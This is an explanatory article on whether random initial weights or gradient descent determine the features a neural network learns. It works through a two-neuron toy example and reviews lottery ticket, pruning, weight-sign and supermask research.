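# How much initialisation and gradient descent each determine the features a large neural network learns

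## What the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a computer sets the weights to random values, a step called initialisation. Training then changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent is the standard method for choosing those changes. By the end of training, parts of the network respond to recognisable properties of the input, such as edges in a photograph, which researchers call features.

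The question is how much of what a trained network learns comes from its random initial weights, and how much from the adjustments gradient descent makes to them. On the usual view, the initial weights only have to be reasonable, and gradient descent produces the features. The lottery ticket hypothesis of 2018 cast doubt on this view by proposing that a random network already contains a small subnetwork unusually well placed to learn. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an explanatory essay, describes the hypothesis as suggesting that much of what matters in training happens at initialisation rather than during optimisation.

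"Determine" can mean several different things here, and a very small network is enough to tell them apart.

### A network with two hidden neurons

There are four possible pictures with two pixels, left and right, each either dark (0) or lit (1). The task is to output 1 when exactly one pixel is lit and 0 otherwise.

A neuron, in the words of 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, an online lesson for beginners, is "a thing that holds a number". The number is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers: here an input layer with the two pixel values, a hidden layer of two neurons, and a single output neuron. Every connection from one layer to the next has a weight. A hidden neuron multiplies each pixel by the weight on its connection, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero:

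h = max(0, w_L · left + w_R · right + b)

The output is a₁h₁ + a₂h₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two outgoing weights. This network has eight adjustable numbers in total. The digit-reading network in the 3Blue1Brown lesson has 13,002, and large language models have billions.

Gradient descent needs a measure of error, such as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error, and training repeats this many times. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the data, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

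### Why the start has to be random

Suppose both hidden neurons start with the same incoming weights, 0.6 (left) and −0.2 (right), the same outgoing weight, 0.5, and a bias that stays at zero. On the picture with only the left pixel lit, both have activation 0.6. The output is 0.6 and should be 1. The gradient for the weight on the left pixel is (0.6 − 1) × 0.5 × 1 = −0.2 for both neurons. With a step size of 0.1, both weights go from 0.6 to 0.62, so the neurons are still identical. They also get equal updates at every later step, on every picture, and so remain identical throughout training.

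So the two neurons are equivalent to one, and one neuron cannot do this task. It would have to be active on the two pictures with a single lit pixel and inactive on the other two. Its totals (before the cut at zero) would then add up to a positive number for the first pair and to zero or less for the second, which is impossible because the two sums are always equal.

*Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, makes the same point with 16 hidden neurons. The largest difference between any two neurons' gradients was 0.00 with constant starting weights and 0.16 with random ones. The chapter notes that a layer of 256 identical neurons acts as a single neuron.

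Initialisation has two easily confused parts, the recipe and the draw. The recipe is the distribution from which the initial weights are sampled. A common recipe for networks of this kind uses a variance of 2 divided by the number of incoming connections, which keeps signals from vanishing or exploding as they pass through many layers. Nobody disputes that a bad recipe can stop a deep network from learning at all. Most of the disagreement concerns the draw, which is the particular set of weights sampled. A computer produces the draw from a seed, a number that starts its random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same draw.

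Now suppose the two neurons start with different weights, 0.6 and −0.2 for the first and −0.1 and 0.5 for the second, with everything else as before. Only the first neuron is active on the left-lit picture, only the second on the right-lit picture, and both on the fully lit picture. One step of size 0.1, using the gradient summed over all four pictures, moves the first neuron's weights to 0.615 and −0.22 and the second's to −0.12 and about 0.52. Every weight has kept its sign and grown in magnitude. With more steps, the weights keep moving in the same directions until the first neuron responds to "left lit, right dark", the second responds to "right lit, left dark", and the network gets all four pictures right.

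### Permutation symmetry

Nothing in the sum a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ depends on which neuron comes first. Swap the two neurons, taking all their incoming and outgoing weights along, and the network computes exactly what it did before. This is permutation symmetry. For a hidden layer of N neurons, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes it as

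Σⱼ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where π is any reordering of the neurons and σ is the operation that each neuron applies to its total (above, the cut at zero).

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the count for a network with three such layers at 10³⁴⁹⁸, and credits the observation about reordering to Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990). In a network with ReLU activations, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Two trained networks can therefore differ in nearly every weight and still compute the same function, so comparing them weight by weight reveals little.

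### Three senses of "determine"

*Which function the network computes.* This is the relation between inputs and outputs, whatever happens in between.

Two networks can compute the same function using different features. Network A is the solution above with its weights rounded off. Its neurons compute max(0, left − right) and max(0, right − left), and its output is their sum. In network B, the first neuron computes left + right, the number of lit pixels. The second computes max(0, left + right − 1), which is positive only when both are lit. The output is the first minus twice the second.

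| Left, right | A: neuron 1 | A: neuron 2 | A: output | B: neuron 1 | B: neuron 2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both have zero error on all four pictures, so gradient descent would stop at either. A compares the pixels and B counts them. (They do come apart on inputs outside the task. For two half-lit pixels A gives 0 and B gives 1. "The same function" always means the same on some set of inputs, and a test on familiar inputs can miss a difference.)

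*Which neuron carries which feature.* In network A the first neuron could as well have been the one for "right lit, left dark".

Initialisation can completely determine the third of these without affecting the first. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the error, so it only reorders the gradient, as *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) derives from the chain rule. If the two neurons in the earlier random start exchange starting weights, each training step on the same data is therefore the original step with the neurons exchanged, and the final network is the original one with the same exchange. It computes the same function from the same two features, and the changed start affects only which neuron has which feature. Ainsworth and colleagues write that the version training reaches, among the equivalent ones, "is determined only by random seed".

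A different start can also change the function the network learns. If one neuron's weights start at 0.6 and −0.2 and the other's at 0.3 and −0.5, neither neuron is active when only the right pixel is lit, so that picture contributes nothing to the gradient. The fully lit picture can only push the weights on the right pixel further down. With biases at zero, the network will output 0 for the right-lit picture however long it trains. This can happen because the error has more than one low point or flat stretch. If the error were shaped like a single bowl, as in some simpler models, every start would lead to the same minimum.

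How often large networks resemble the harmless swap, and how often they resemble the bad start, is an empirical question. In the second sense, the answer also depends on what counts as a feature. In the toy network, each feature has its own neuron. In a large image-recognition network, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They therefore define a feature as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. The term has since been used more broadly, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, components of circuits, and the entries in a dictionary that a second model, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. Two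 networks could match on directions but not neuron by neuron.

Deep learning theorists use "feature learning" in yet another sense. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that they look at how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in the weights, and compare these sensitivities between pairs of inputs. They say feature learning has occurred if that comparison changes during training. This definition is precise, but it doesn't specify what any feature represents.

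### The question as a set of interventions

Initialisation and training act together, so the question of what share of a trained network is due to its initialisation has no clear answer in the abstract. It is clearer to ask what would change in the trained network if we changed one factor and kept the others fixed.

- **Change the initial weights and keep the data**, in the same order. Whatever stays the same does not depend on the draw. The change can be very small: *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) includes an experiment that alters a single starting weight slightly.
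- **Change the data order and keep the initial weights.** If the start fixed the outcome, the order in which examples arrive should matter little.
- **Freeze some weights** at their random values and train the rest. Freeze the hidden neurons of the toy network at their first random start, and no outgoing weights solve the task: the left-lit picture requires 1.67, the right-lit one requires 2, and the fully lit picture then gives 1.47 where it should give 0. Add a third frozen neuron with incoming weights 0.3 and 0.3, and outgoing weights of 6.25, 7.5 and about −9.17 solve it exactly. So random features that are too few for a task may suffice once there are more of them, which is one reason why the size of the network keeps coming up in this debate.
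- **Replace gradient descent with another search**, for example by drawing complete sets of random weights until one happens to fit the data. If the result looks like what gradient descent finds, gradient descent is not what explains it.

One can also change the data themselves, or the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections.

The first two interventions are surprisingly hard to find in the literature, because "different seeds" usually means that the initial weights and the data order both changed. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier work for mixing up the two effects. They separated them by crossing 25 seeds for the weights with 25 for the data order, which gave 625 runs on each of three datasets, and used a 15-by-15 grid on a fourth. However, "weight initialisation" in their study covers only a new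 final layer of 2,048 weights on top of a language model with 340 million, nearly all of them already trained.

Later model collections often return to using one seed for both the initial weights and the data. This is how the seed works in van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues' *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 50 training runs of small language models. The software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so each run gets sequences that no other run has, not just a different order. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both in some experiments and only the initial weights in others.

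Models can also be mislabelled. The PolyPythias release includes "weight-seed" models that supposedly differ from the original only in their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) checked the saved files and found that the random weights did differ at step 0, but by step 1 the original model's weights had replaced them. The data order was also the same as the original's. The differences between these models came from a leftover first gradient in the optimiser's memory and small numerical effects, so comparing them is not a clean test of initialisation. The paper also points out that a change of hardware alters the order in which a computer adds up gradients, and that the rounding differences can accumulate over a long run, so two runs with the same seeds can still differ.

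### Four views

Researchers give four broad answers, which overlap. One may be right about which neuron represents a feature while another is right about which features appear.

- **Training selects.** The random network already contains the useful parts, and gradient descent mostly finds and strengthens them; a commenter under *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* calls this a selection process as opposed to a construction process.
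- **Training builds.** Gradient descent constructs, step by step, features that the random weights did not contain.
- **The architecture favours.** The arrangement of the network makes some functions far more common than others among all possible weight settings, so nearly any search that fits the data will tend to end up with one of those.
- **The data decide.** The structure of the data calls for particular features, and separately trained networks arrive at the same ones, a hypothesis that Olah and colleagues call universality.

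## The view that training selects what is already there

The selection view grew out of an experiment on pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network. Engineers had long known that they could often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when the remaining smaller network was trained from scratch with new random weights, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, instead reset the remaining weights to the random values they had before training. The small network could then learn as well as the large one.

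### Frankle and Carbin's experiment

Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, goes as follows.

1. Draw random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, typically 20% of those that remain. A list of ones and zeros, the mask, records which weights stay and which go.
4. Return every surviving weight to its saved initial value, hold the removed ones at zero, and go back to step 2.

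Three rounds leave about 51% of the weights, seven leave 21% and fifteen leave 3.5%.

The main test used Lenet, a small network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the network was pruned to 21% of its weights and reset, it reached its lowest error on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. At 13.5%, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. Its performance fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets, because their weights had "won the initialization lottery".

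As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random initial values for the surviving weights, three times per ticket. The reinitialised networks fell below the full network's accuracy when 21% of the weights remained, while the original tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, a ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as its reinitialised versions and ended half a percentage point more accurate. So the mask alone does not explain the tickets' performance, at least in this network.

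Three small convolutional networks, a standard design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, behaved similarly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and gained up to 3.5 points of accuracy. But in two of the three, the accuracy of the reinitialised versions held steady or even improved under moderate pruning, so in those networks the mask had some value even without its original weights.

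### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network's initial weights contain a much smaller subset that can train at least as well as the full network. When all the other weights are set to zero, the remaining network reaches its lowest validation error in no more training steps than the full network, and its test accuracy at that point is at least as high. The experiment supports the existence of such a subset in small networks.

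Frankle and Carbin then conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised subnetwork. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a larger network contains more candidate subnetworks. They described the conjecture as untested.

The idea that gradient descent matters less than people assumed depends on the conjecture. Even if the hypothesis is true and a subnetwork can learn the task alone, that subnetwork need not do the learning when all the weights train together. The full network might instead spread the learning over many weights.

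Even the conjecture leaves gradient descent with plenty to do. If winning tickets began close to their final values, one could say that initialisation had nearly produced the trained network by luck. Frankle and Carbin checked this and found the opposite: the weights in a ticket move further during training than the other weights do. (Some masks do make a random network perform well with no weight training at all, but that is a separate finding, and the next section covers it.)

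Another difficulty turned out to be more serious. In this experiment, the mask that defines a ticket comes from the end of training, not from looking at the random network. For Lenet, about 2 to the power 197,000 masks keep 21% of the weights, so choosing one could in principle carry up to 197,000 bits of information from the trained network back to the start. A ticket's success might therefore depend as much on that information as on the random weights.

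### What happened in larger networks

Even in the first experiments, the result depended on the learning rate (the size of the training steps). On VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual rate, and the reset networks did no better than reinitialised ones. They found tickets at that rate only with warmup, in which the learning rate climbs gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. On a 20-layer residual network, which has shortcut connections around its layers, they found none at the usual rate even with warmup.

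Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, then challenged the role of the initial weights. They removed up to 80% of VGG-19's weights and gave the rest new random values, and the retrained network still matched the full one. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this at the same level of pruning, but replied that initialisation matters when more weights are removed. With warmup, they found tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, and reinitialised networks of that size did much worse. Both results can hold because the particular draw matters when a network has barely enough weights for its task, and much less when it has weights to spare, as an ordinary, unpruned network does.

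Resetting to initialisation failed altogether on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues traced the failure to the order of the data. They made two copies of one set of weights and trained each to the end on the same examples, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images.

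To compare the resulting weights W₁ and W₂, they moved in a straight line from one to the other and measured the error E along the way. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its two ends:

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], with α between 0 and 1

They counted the network as stable if the barrier was below two percentage points. Stable meant that data order no longer affected which low-error region the network ended up in.

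A barrier between two runs shows that they settled in different places in weight space, but they may still have learned the same features. For example, swapping the neurons of network A from the two-pixel example gives a network that computes the same function from the same features. Halfway between the two networks, however, every incoming weight is zero and the output is 0 for all four pictures.

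Frankle and colleagues found that LeNet was stable from initialisation. For every other unpruned network they tried, error on the line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. They then trained each network before copying it, and every network became stable early in training. They ran the same test on pruned networks and compared the results with the accuracy lost by resetting the weights to their initial values.

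| Network and data | Accuracy lost when reset to initialisation (points) | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 0.1 | initialisation | initialisation |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

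With its surviving weights reset to their initial values, the pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7% accuracy, hardly better than the 73.4% it reached with new random weights. Rewinding fixed this by keeping the same pruning mask but returning the surviving weights to their values at an early training step. If that step was late enough for the pruned network to be stable, it matched the full network's accuracy.

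This pattern makes sense if the mask is specific to one solution. Pruning removes the weights that one run's solution didn't need. If a second run from the same initial weights reaches a different solution, it may need some of the removed weights. After a few epochs, the solution that training will reach is settled, so the mask works for runs started from that point.

This was a setback for the selection view. In the ImageNet networks, the initial weights alone did not determine even the region where training would end. The rewound weights are also no longer random, since by epoch 5 ResNet-50 has been trained on every image five times. Frankle and colleagues themselves dropped the term "winning ticket" for rewound networks.

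Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, partly restored the case for resetting to initialisation. They reasoned that if instability was the obstacle, one could stabilise the training and leave the reset point at initialisation. The simplest way is to use a larger batch, because averaging over more examples at each step reduces the noise from their order. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the conventional batch size of 128, reset networks did no better than reinitialised ones. Results were intermediate at around 512, and resetting to initialisation worked at larger sizes. They report similar results for ResNet-50.

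This also strengthens the stability explanation. Frankle and colleagues had mostly observed that stability and success occur together, whereas Maene and colleagues changed the stability and found that success changed with it. They suggest that all networks contain tickets and that noisy training explains failures to find them. But they did not take this as support for selection, because of what the tickets turned out to do.

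### Tickets relearn the solution they came from

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) compared trained lottery tickets with the pruned networks that supplied their masks. One ticket was a LeNet with 95% of its weights removed and the rest reset to their initial values. The other was a ResNet-50 with 80% removed and the rest rewound to their values at step 2,000.

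The LeNet tickets started closer to the pruned network than networks reinitialised with random weights under the same mask (a distance of 13.6 against 17.5), and after training they were more than three times closer. For ResNet-50, the final distances were 39 for tickets and 216 for reinitialised networks. There was no barrier on the straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned network, but there was one on the line from a reinitialised network.

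Trained ResNet-50 tickets also made predictions similar to the pruned network's, disagreeing with it on 9.4% of test images, compared with 20.3% for reinitialised networks. This gap slightly overstates the tickets' similarity, because the reinitialised networks were also less accurate and would disagree more for that reason alone. A fairer comparison is with networks that Evci and colleagues trained and pruned separately, which were as accurate as the tickets but disagreed with the pruned network on 16.2% of images.

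Combining several networks into one predictor usually helps when they make different mistakes. Combining five separately pruned networks gained 2.15 points, while combining five tickets gained only 0.54, so the tickets were mostly making the same mistakes. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from.

Similar endpoints could still be a side effect of stable training and have nothing to do with why tickets succeed. Maene and colleagues tested this by forbidding the relearning. They added a penalty to the training error that pushed the weights θ away from every solution θᵣ found in earlier pruning rounds:

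penalty = λ × average over earlier solutions of cos²(θ, θᵣ)

The cosine between the two sets of surviving weights is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For unrelated networks it is close to 0. With this penalty the winning tickets disappeared, and reset networks performed about as well as reinitialised ones. The penalty had no noticeable effect on the reinitialised networks, so it was not simply making training harder. Reversing its sign, so that it pulled the weights toward earlier solutions, produced winning tickets even when training was unstable, though they were not quite as good as rewound ones.

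They disagree with Evci and colleagues on one detail, finding that tickets and their parent networks lay in one connected low-error region only at moderate levels of pruning. After very light or very heavy pruning, a barrier appeared between successive solutions, although these solutions still pointed in much more similar directions than unrelated networks would.

### What the mask encodes

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains geometrically how a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, can lead a network back to a solution. In a space with one axis per weight, every possible network is a point, and the trained network sits in a region of low error. The mask confines the network to the flat slice of this space where all the removed weights are zero. If there are only two weights, removing the second leaves a line, and training can succeed only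 if that line crosses the low-error region.

Setting a trained network's smallest weights to zero moves the network only a little, so the slice of weight space in which those weights are zero passes close to the trained network. After light pruning, the network is still inside the low-error region. After heavier pruning it falls outside, but the slice still cuts through the region, and retraining finds a low-error point within the slice.

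Paul and colleagues tested this by following networks from one pruning round to the next. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, successive solutions matched the full network's accuracy and connected to each other without a barrier when rewound to step 5,000, but did neither when rewound to step 0 or step 1,250. With further pruning, the solutions stopped being connected at about the same point as they stopped matching the full network's accuracy. They also perturbed networks at the rewinding step by as much as one round of pruning does, and training still returned to the same region. This robustness lets gradient descent use the information in the mask.

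These results weaken the selection reading, which holds that a good subnetwork sits in the random weights and training finds it. In the experiments, training first finds a solution, the mask records which weights can be removed from that solution, and retraining returns to the same solution. Maene and colleagues conclude that pruning could not have found these tickets without the full training that came before.

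A defender of the selection view can still point out that the same mask does worse with new random weights than with the original ones, so the original weights contribute something. In stable training, the initial weights also determine which region the network ends up in, and a mask made for that region naturally suits the weights that lead there. Initialisation therefore affects which of several solutions training reaches, but this does not require the features of that solution to be present at the start.

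### The signs of the weights

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) tested which part of the original draw, if any, matters by changing the surviving initial weights before retraining. The changes were to draw new values, shuffle the old ones within each layer, or replace each weight with a positive or negative constant. All three worked as well as the original weights, but only when each new value kept the sign of the old one. Even a network whose surviving weights within each layer differed only in sign trained as well as the original ticket.

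Most of the detail in the initial weights was unnecessary in these small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that gradient descent works well as long as the weights have the right signs, but has trouble moving a weight across zero.

"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" also reports that freezing the removed weights at their initial values gave worse results than setting them to zero. The paper favours the explanation that "masking is training", meaning that pruning mostly removes weights that training was already moving toward zero, and applying the mask moves them the rest of the way.

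Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, solve a small case exactly. A single hidden neuron computes a · max(0, wx) and is trained to fit the target max(0, x). They assume that a and w start with equal magnitude, and training keeps their magnitudes equal.

- If a and w both start positive, training succeeds.
- If w starts negative, the neuron is active only for negative x, where the target is zero. Training shrinks its output but never makes it respond to positive x.
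- If w starts positive and a negative, the output is negative where it should be positive. Both weights shrink toward zero and get stuck there.

With random signs, training therefore fails in three cases out of four. If the neuron also has irrelevant inputs, each with its own weight, training instead preserves a² = w₁² + w₂² + …. The weight on the useful input, w₁, can then pass through zero while the other weights keep the sum positive. This lets the neuron correct a wrong sign on w₁, but not on a, because a can reach zero only if every incoming weight does too.

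Suppose training has corrected the sign of w₁, and pruning then removes the irrelevant inputs. Resetting the weights to their initial values restores the wrong sign, and training can no longer correct it without the extra inputs. Learning rate rewinding instead keeps the trained weights, including the corrected sign, and restarts only the schedule of step sizes. This lowers the chance of failure from three in four to one in two. Gadhikar and Burkholz report that in standard networks, too, learning rate rewinding flips more signs than resetting does, mainly in the early rounds while many weights remain.

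Larger networks have given similar results. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) recount an earlier finding that signs without magnitudes were not enough in such networks. They attribute this to the normalisation layers, which rescale activations and whose settings depend on magnitude. After changing the training to reduce this dependence, they transferred the mask and signs of a trained ResNet-50 to a network with new random magnitudes. With 27% of the weights left, it reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.26% for the full network.

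Zhou and colleagues kept the signs of the *initial* weights, which suggests that the random draw matters to some extent. Oh and colleagues instead used the signs of *trained* weights, which gradient descent had been free to change. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right signs are enough to train a sparse network from scratch, but describes finding them without first training a full network as an open challenge.

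### Tickets that work on other datasets

In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) took tickets found on one image dataset and trained them on others. They used six datasets, ranging from clothing and house numbers to ImageNet, and replaced only the final layer, since the number of classes differs. Tickets from the two largest datasets did almost as well on each dataset as tickets found on that dataset. If a ticket were a lucky fragment of the solution to one task, it should be of little use for another. For VGG-19, tickets also mostly carried over between SGD with momentum and Adam.

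Larger source datasets gave better tickets, and so did more varied ones. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and tickets found on it transferred better, even to simple target datasets.

This suggests that a ticket is a generally good starting point for learning about images, not one fitted in advance to a single task. That is consistent with Frankle and Carbin's observation that ticket weights move further than others during training. But the transfer results are weaker evidence about random initialisation than they might seem, because Morcos and colleagues rewound their tickets to an early point in training instead of to initialisation. They used the end of epoch 1 for the smaller datasets and epoch 3 for the two large ones, ImageNet and Places365. An ImageNet ticket therefore combines weights trained on ImageNet for three epochs with a mask from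 the end of ImageNet training. Evci and colleagues point out that ordinary trained networks also transfer from large datasets to small ones, and that tickets may simply inherit this.

In one control, Morcos and colleagues shuffled the mask. Performance fell somewhat when they shuffled it within each layer, which preserved the number of weights in each layer but not their pattern, and fell dramatically when they shuffled it across the whole network. Much of the mask's value therefore comes from setting roughly how many weights each layer keeps. They tested only image classification, so it is unclear how far these results extend to other kinds of data.

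### Tickets in language models

Results for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, resemble those for large image networks. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that tickets in larger networks, including Transformers, were found by resetting weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes the same restriction for deeper models and treats the efficient search for highly accurate tickets near initialisation as an open problem.

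*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the lottery vocabulary, but for models that have already learned a great deal. It studies the stage at which developers adjust a trained model by rewarding good answers. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this stage changed only a sparse subset of the weights. Training that subset alone, with everything else frozen, gave nearly the same model as full training. In one case it scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, against 69.8% for full training. More than 99.9% of the weights in the two versions agreed to within 0.0001, though much of that agreement is automatic, since neither version changes the weights outside the subset. The paper notes that learning a new task from random weights might require training all of them.

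*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that training a randomly chosen subset of the weights is enough for reinforcement learning, provided the subset is large enough. If so, reinforcement learning does not depend on the particular subset it happens to change. In both cases the useful features come from earlier training, so neither result is evidence about what random weights contain.

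Menezes, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TwIST*, train many overlapping subnetworks of a language model in parallel and repeatedly merge them, which yields small networks that need no further training. They call these networks "golden tickets", but their quality comes from the training procedure.

### Watching features form in a toy network

None of these experiments tests the original conjecture directly. A direct test would follow a full network from its first training step and check whether its final features grow from places that were already promising. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) does this in a network small enough to interpret.

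The task is to decide whether a logical formula is true. Each clause of the formula holds when four particular inputs are all on, and the formula is true if any clause holds. A hidden neuron that pushes the output toward "true" detects a clause by having positive weights on all four of the clause's inputs. Neurons that push it toward "false" instead have one positive weight and three negative ones. The weights here are the combined effect of two layers, which can be multiplied together. For each pairing of a neuron with a clause, we can therefore count how many weights have the wrong sign at any point in training.

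In full networks with 32 hidden neurons, 59% of the pairings that ended with an exact pattern had started with at most one sign wrong, compared with 39% of all pairings. The random start therefore influenced the outcome, as the selection view predicts. But about four in ten of the final patterns came from pairings that had started with more than one sign wrong. Many pairings that started close to a pattern also failed to end with one, mostly on neurons where several patterns were competing. Gradient descent also determined which patterns could share a neuron.

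Bebchuk and Shavit then removed half of the first-layer weights and reset the rest to their initial values. With a mask taken from a trained network, 69% of the eventual patterns started with at most one sign wrong, compared with 55% for a random mask. Both masks produced the same overall share of near-patterns, 37%, but the trained mask put more of them where the network would later use them. Accuracy after retraining was 76.7% with the trained mask and 73.6% with the random one, compared with 77.1% for the full network.

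This is the best support these experiments give the selection view, but the setting favours that view. Four random signs are all positive or have just one negative 5 times in 16. A feature in a large network can depend on hundreds of weights, and random signs would be within one of the required pattern far less often. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas.

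## Subnetworks that work with untrained weights

A winning ticket still needs training, but large random networks also contain subnetworks that can already do the task with every remaining weight at its random starting value. Researchers call these subnetworks strong tickets, and their existence strengthens the case for the selection view.

### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues found early examples by applying masks from trained networks to the original random weights and measuring accuracy without retraining. They called masks that worked in this test supermasks. On MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%, the usual mask, which keeps the weights that are largest after training, gave nearly 40%. A mask that favoured large weights whose sign had not changed during training gave 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing every surviving weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures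 to 86% and 41%.

These masks all came from a trained network, so Zhou and colleagues also tried learning a mask directly. They froze the random weights and gave each one a probability of staying in the network. At every step they drew a mask from these probabilities, and SGD adjusted the probabilities to lower the error. They got better results when they scaled up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones.

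| Network and data | Mask taken from training | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

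Zhou and colleagues maintained that masking is itself training, rather than a sign that the random network was nearly finished before training began, and a further experiment supports their view. They set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it toward zero, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. After retraining, these networks did as well as ordinary tickets under light pruning and better under heavy pruning. The opposite rule, which zeroed the weights that had moved away from zero, did worse than zeroing the same number at random. A good mask therefore reproduces, in a crude all-or-nothing form, some of the changes that gradient descent would have made.

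### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues suspected that drawing a new mask at every step made learning unstable (*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, 2019). Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score instead of a probability. The network uses only the weights with the top k% of scores in each layer. SGD updates the scores but not the weights.

For a connection with weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

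new score = old score − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

where α is the step size, L the error, I_v the total input to v, and Z_u the activation of u. A weight outside the current subnetwork also gets updates, so it can "pop up" into the top k% later. (Strictly, a small change in a score usually changes nothing, because the same weights stay on top. The algorithm ignores this and computes the gradient as if the score fed directly into the network.)

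The product (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u is the gradient that ordinary training would use to change w. Suppose w is −0.4, this gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent would move the weight to −0.45, away from zero. Edge-popup leaves it at −0.4 and raises its score by 0.02. If the gradient were −0.5, ordinary training would move the weight to −0.35, closer to zero, and edge-popup would lower its score by 0.02. A weight's score therefore rises when gradient descent would move the weight away from zero and falls when it would move the weight towards zero.

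On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is greatest when half the weights are kept. In a sufficiently widened version of the six-layer network, a subnetwork with half the random weights performed as well as the full network did after ordinary training. Wider networks gave better subnetworks even when the subnetwork size was fixed, so the gain came partly from having more subnetworks to choose from.

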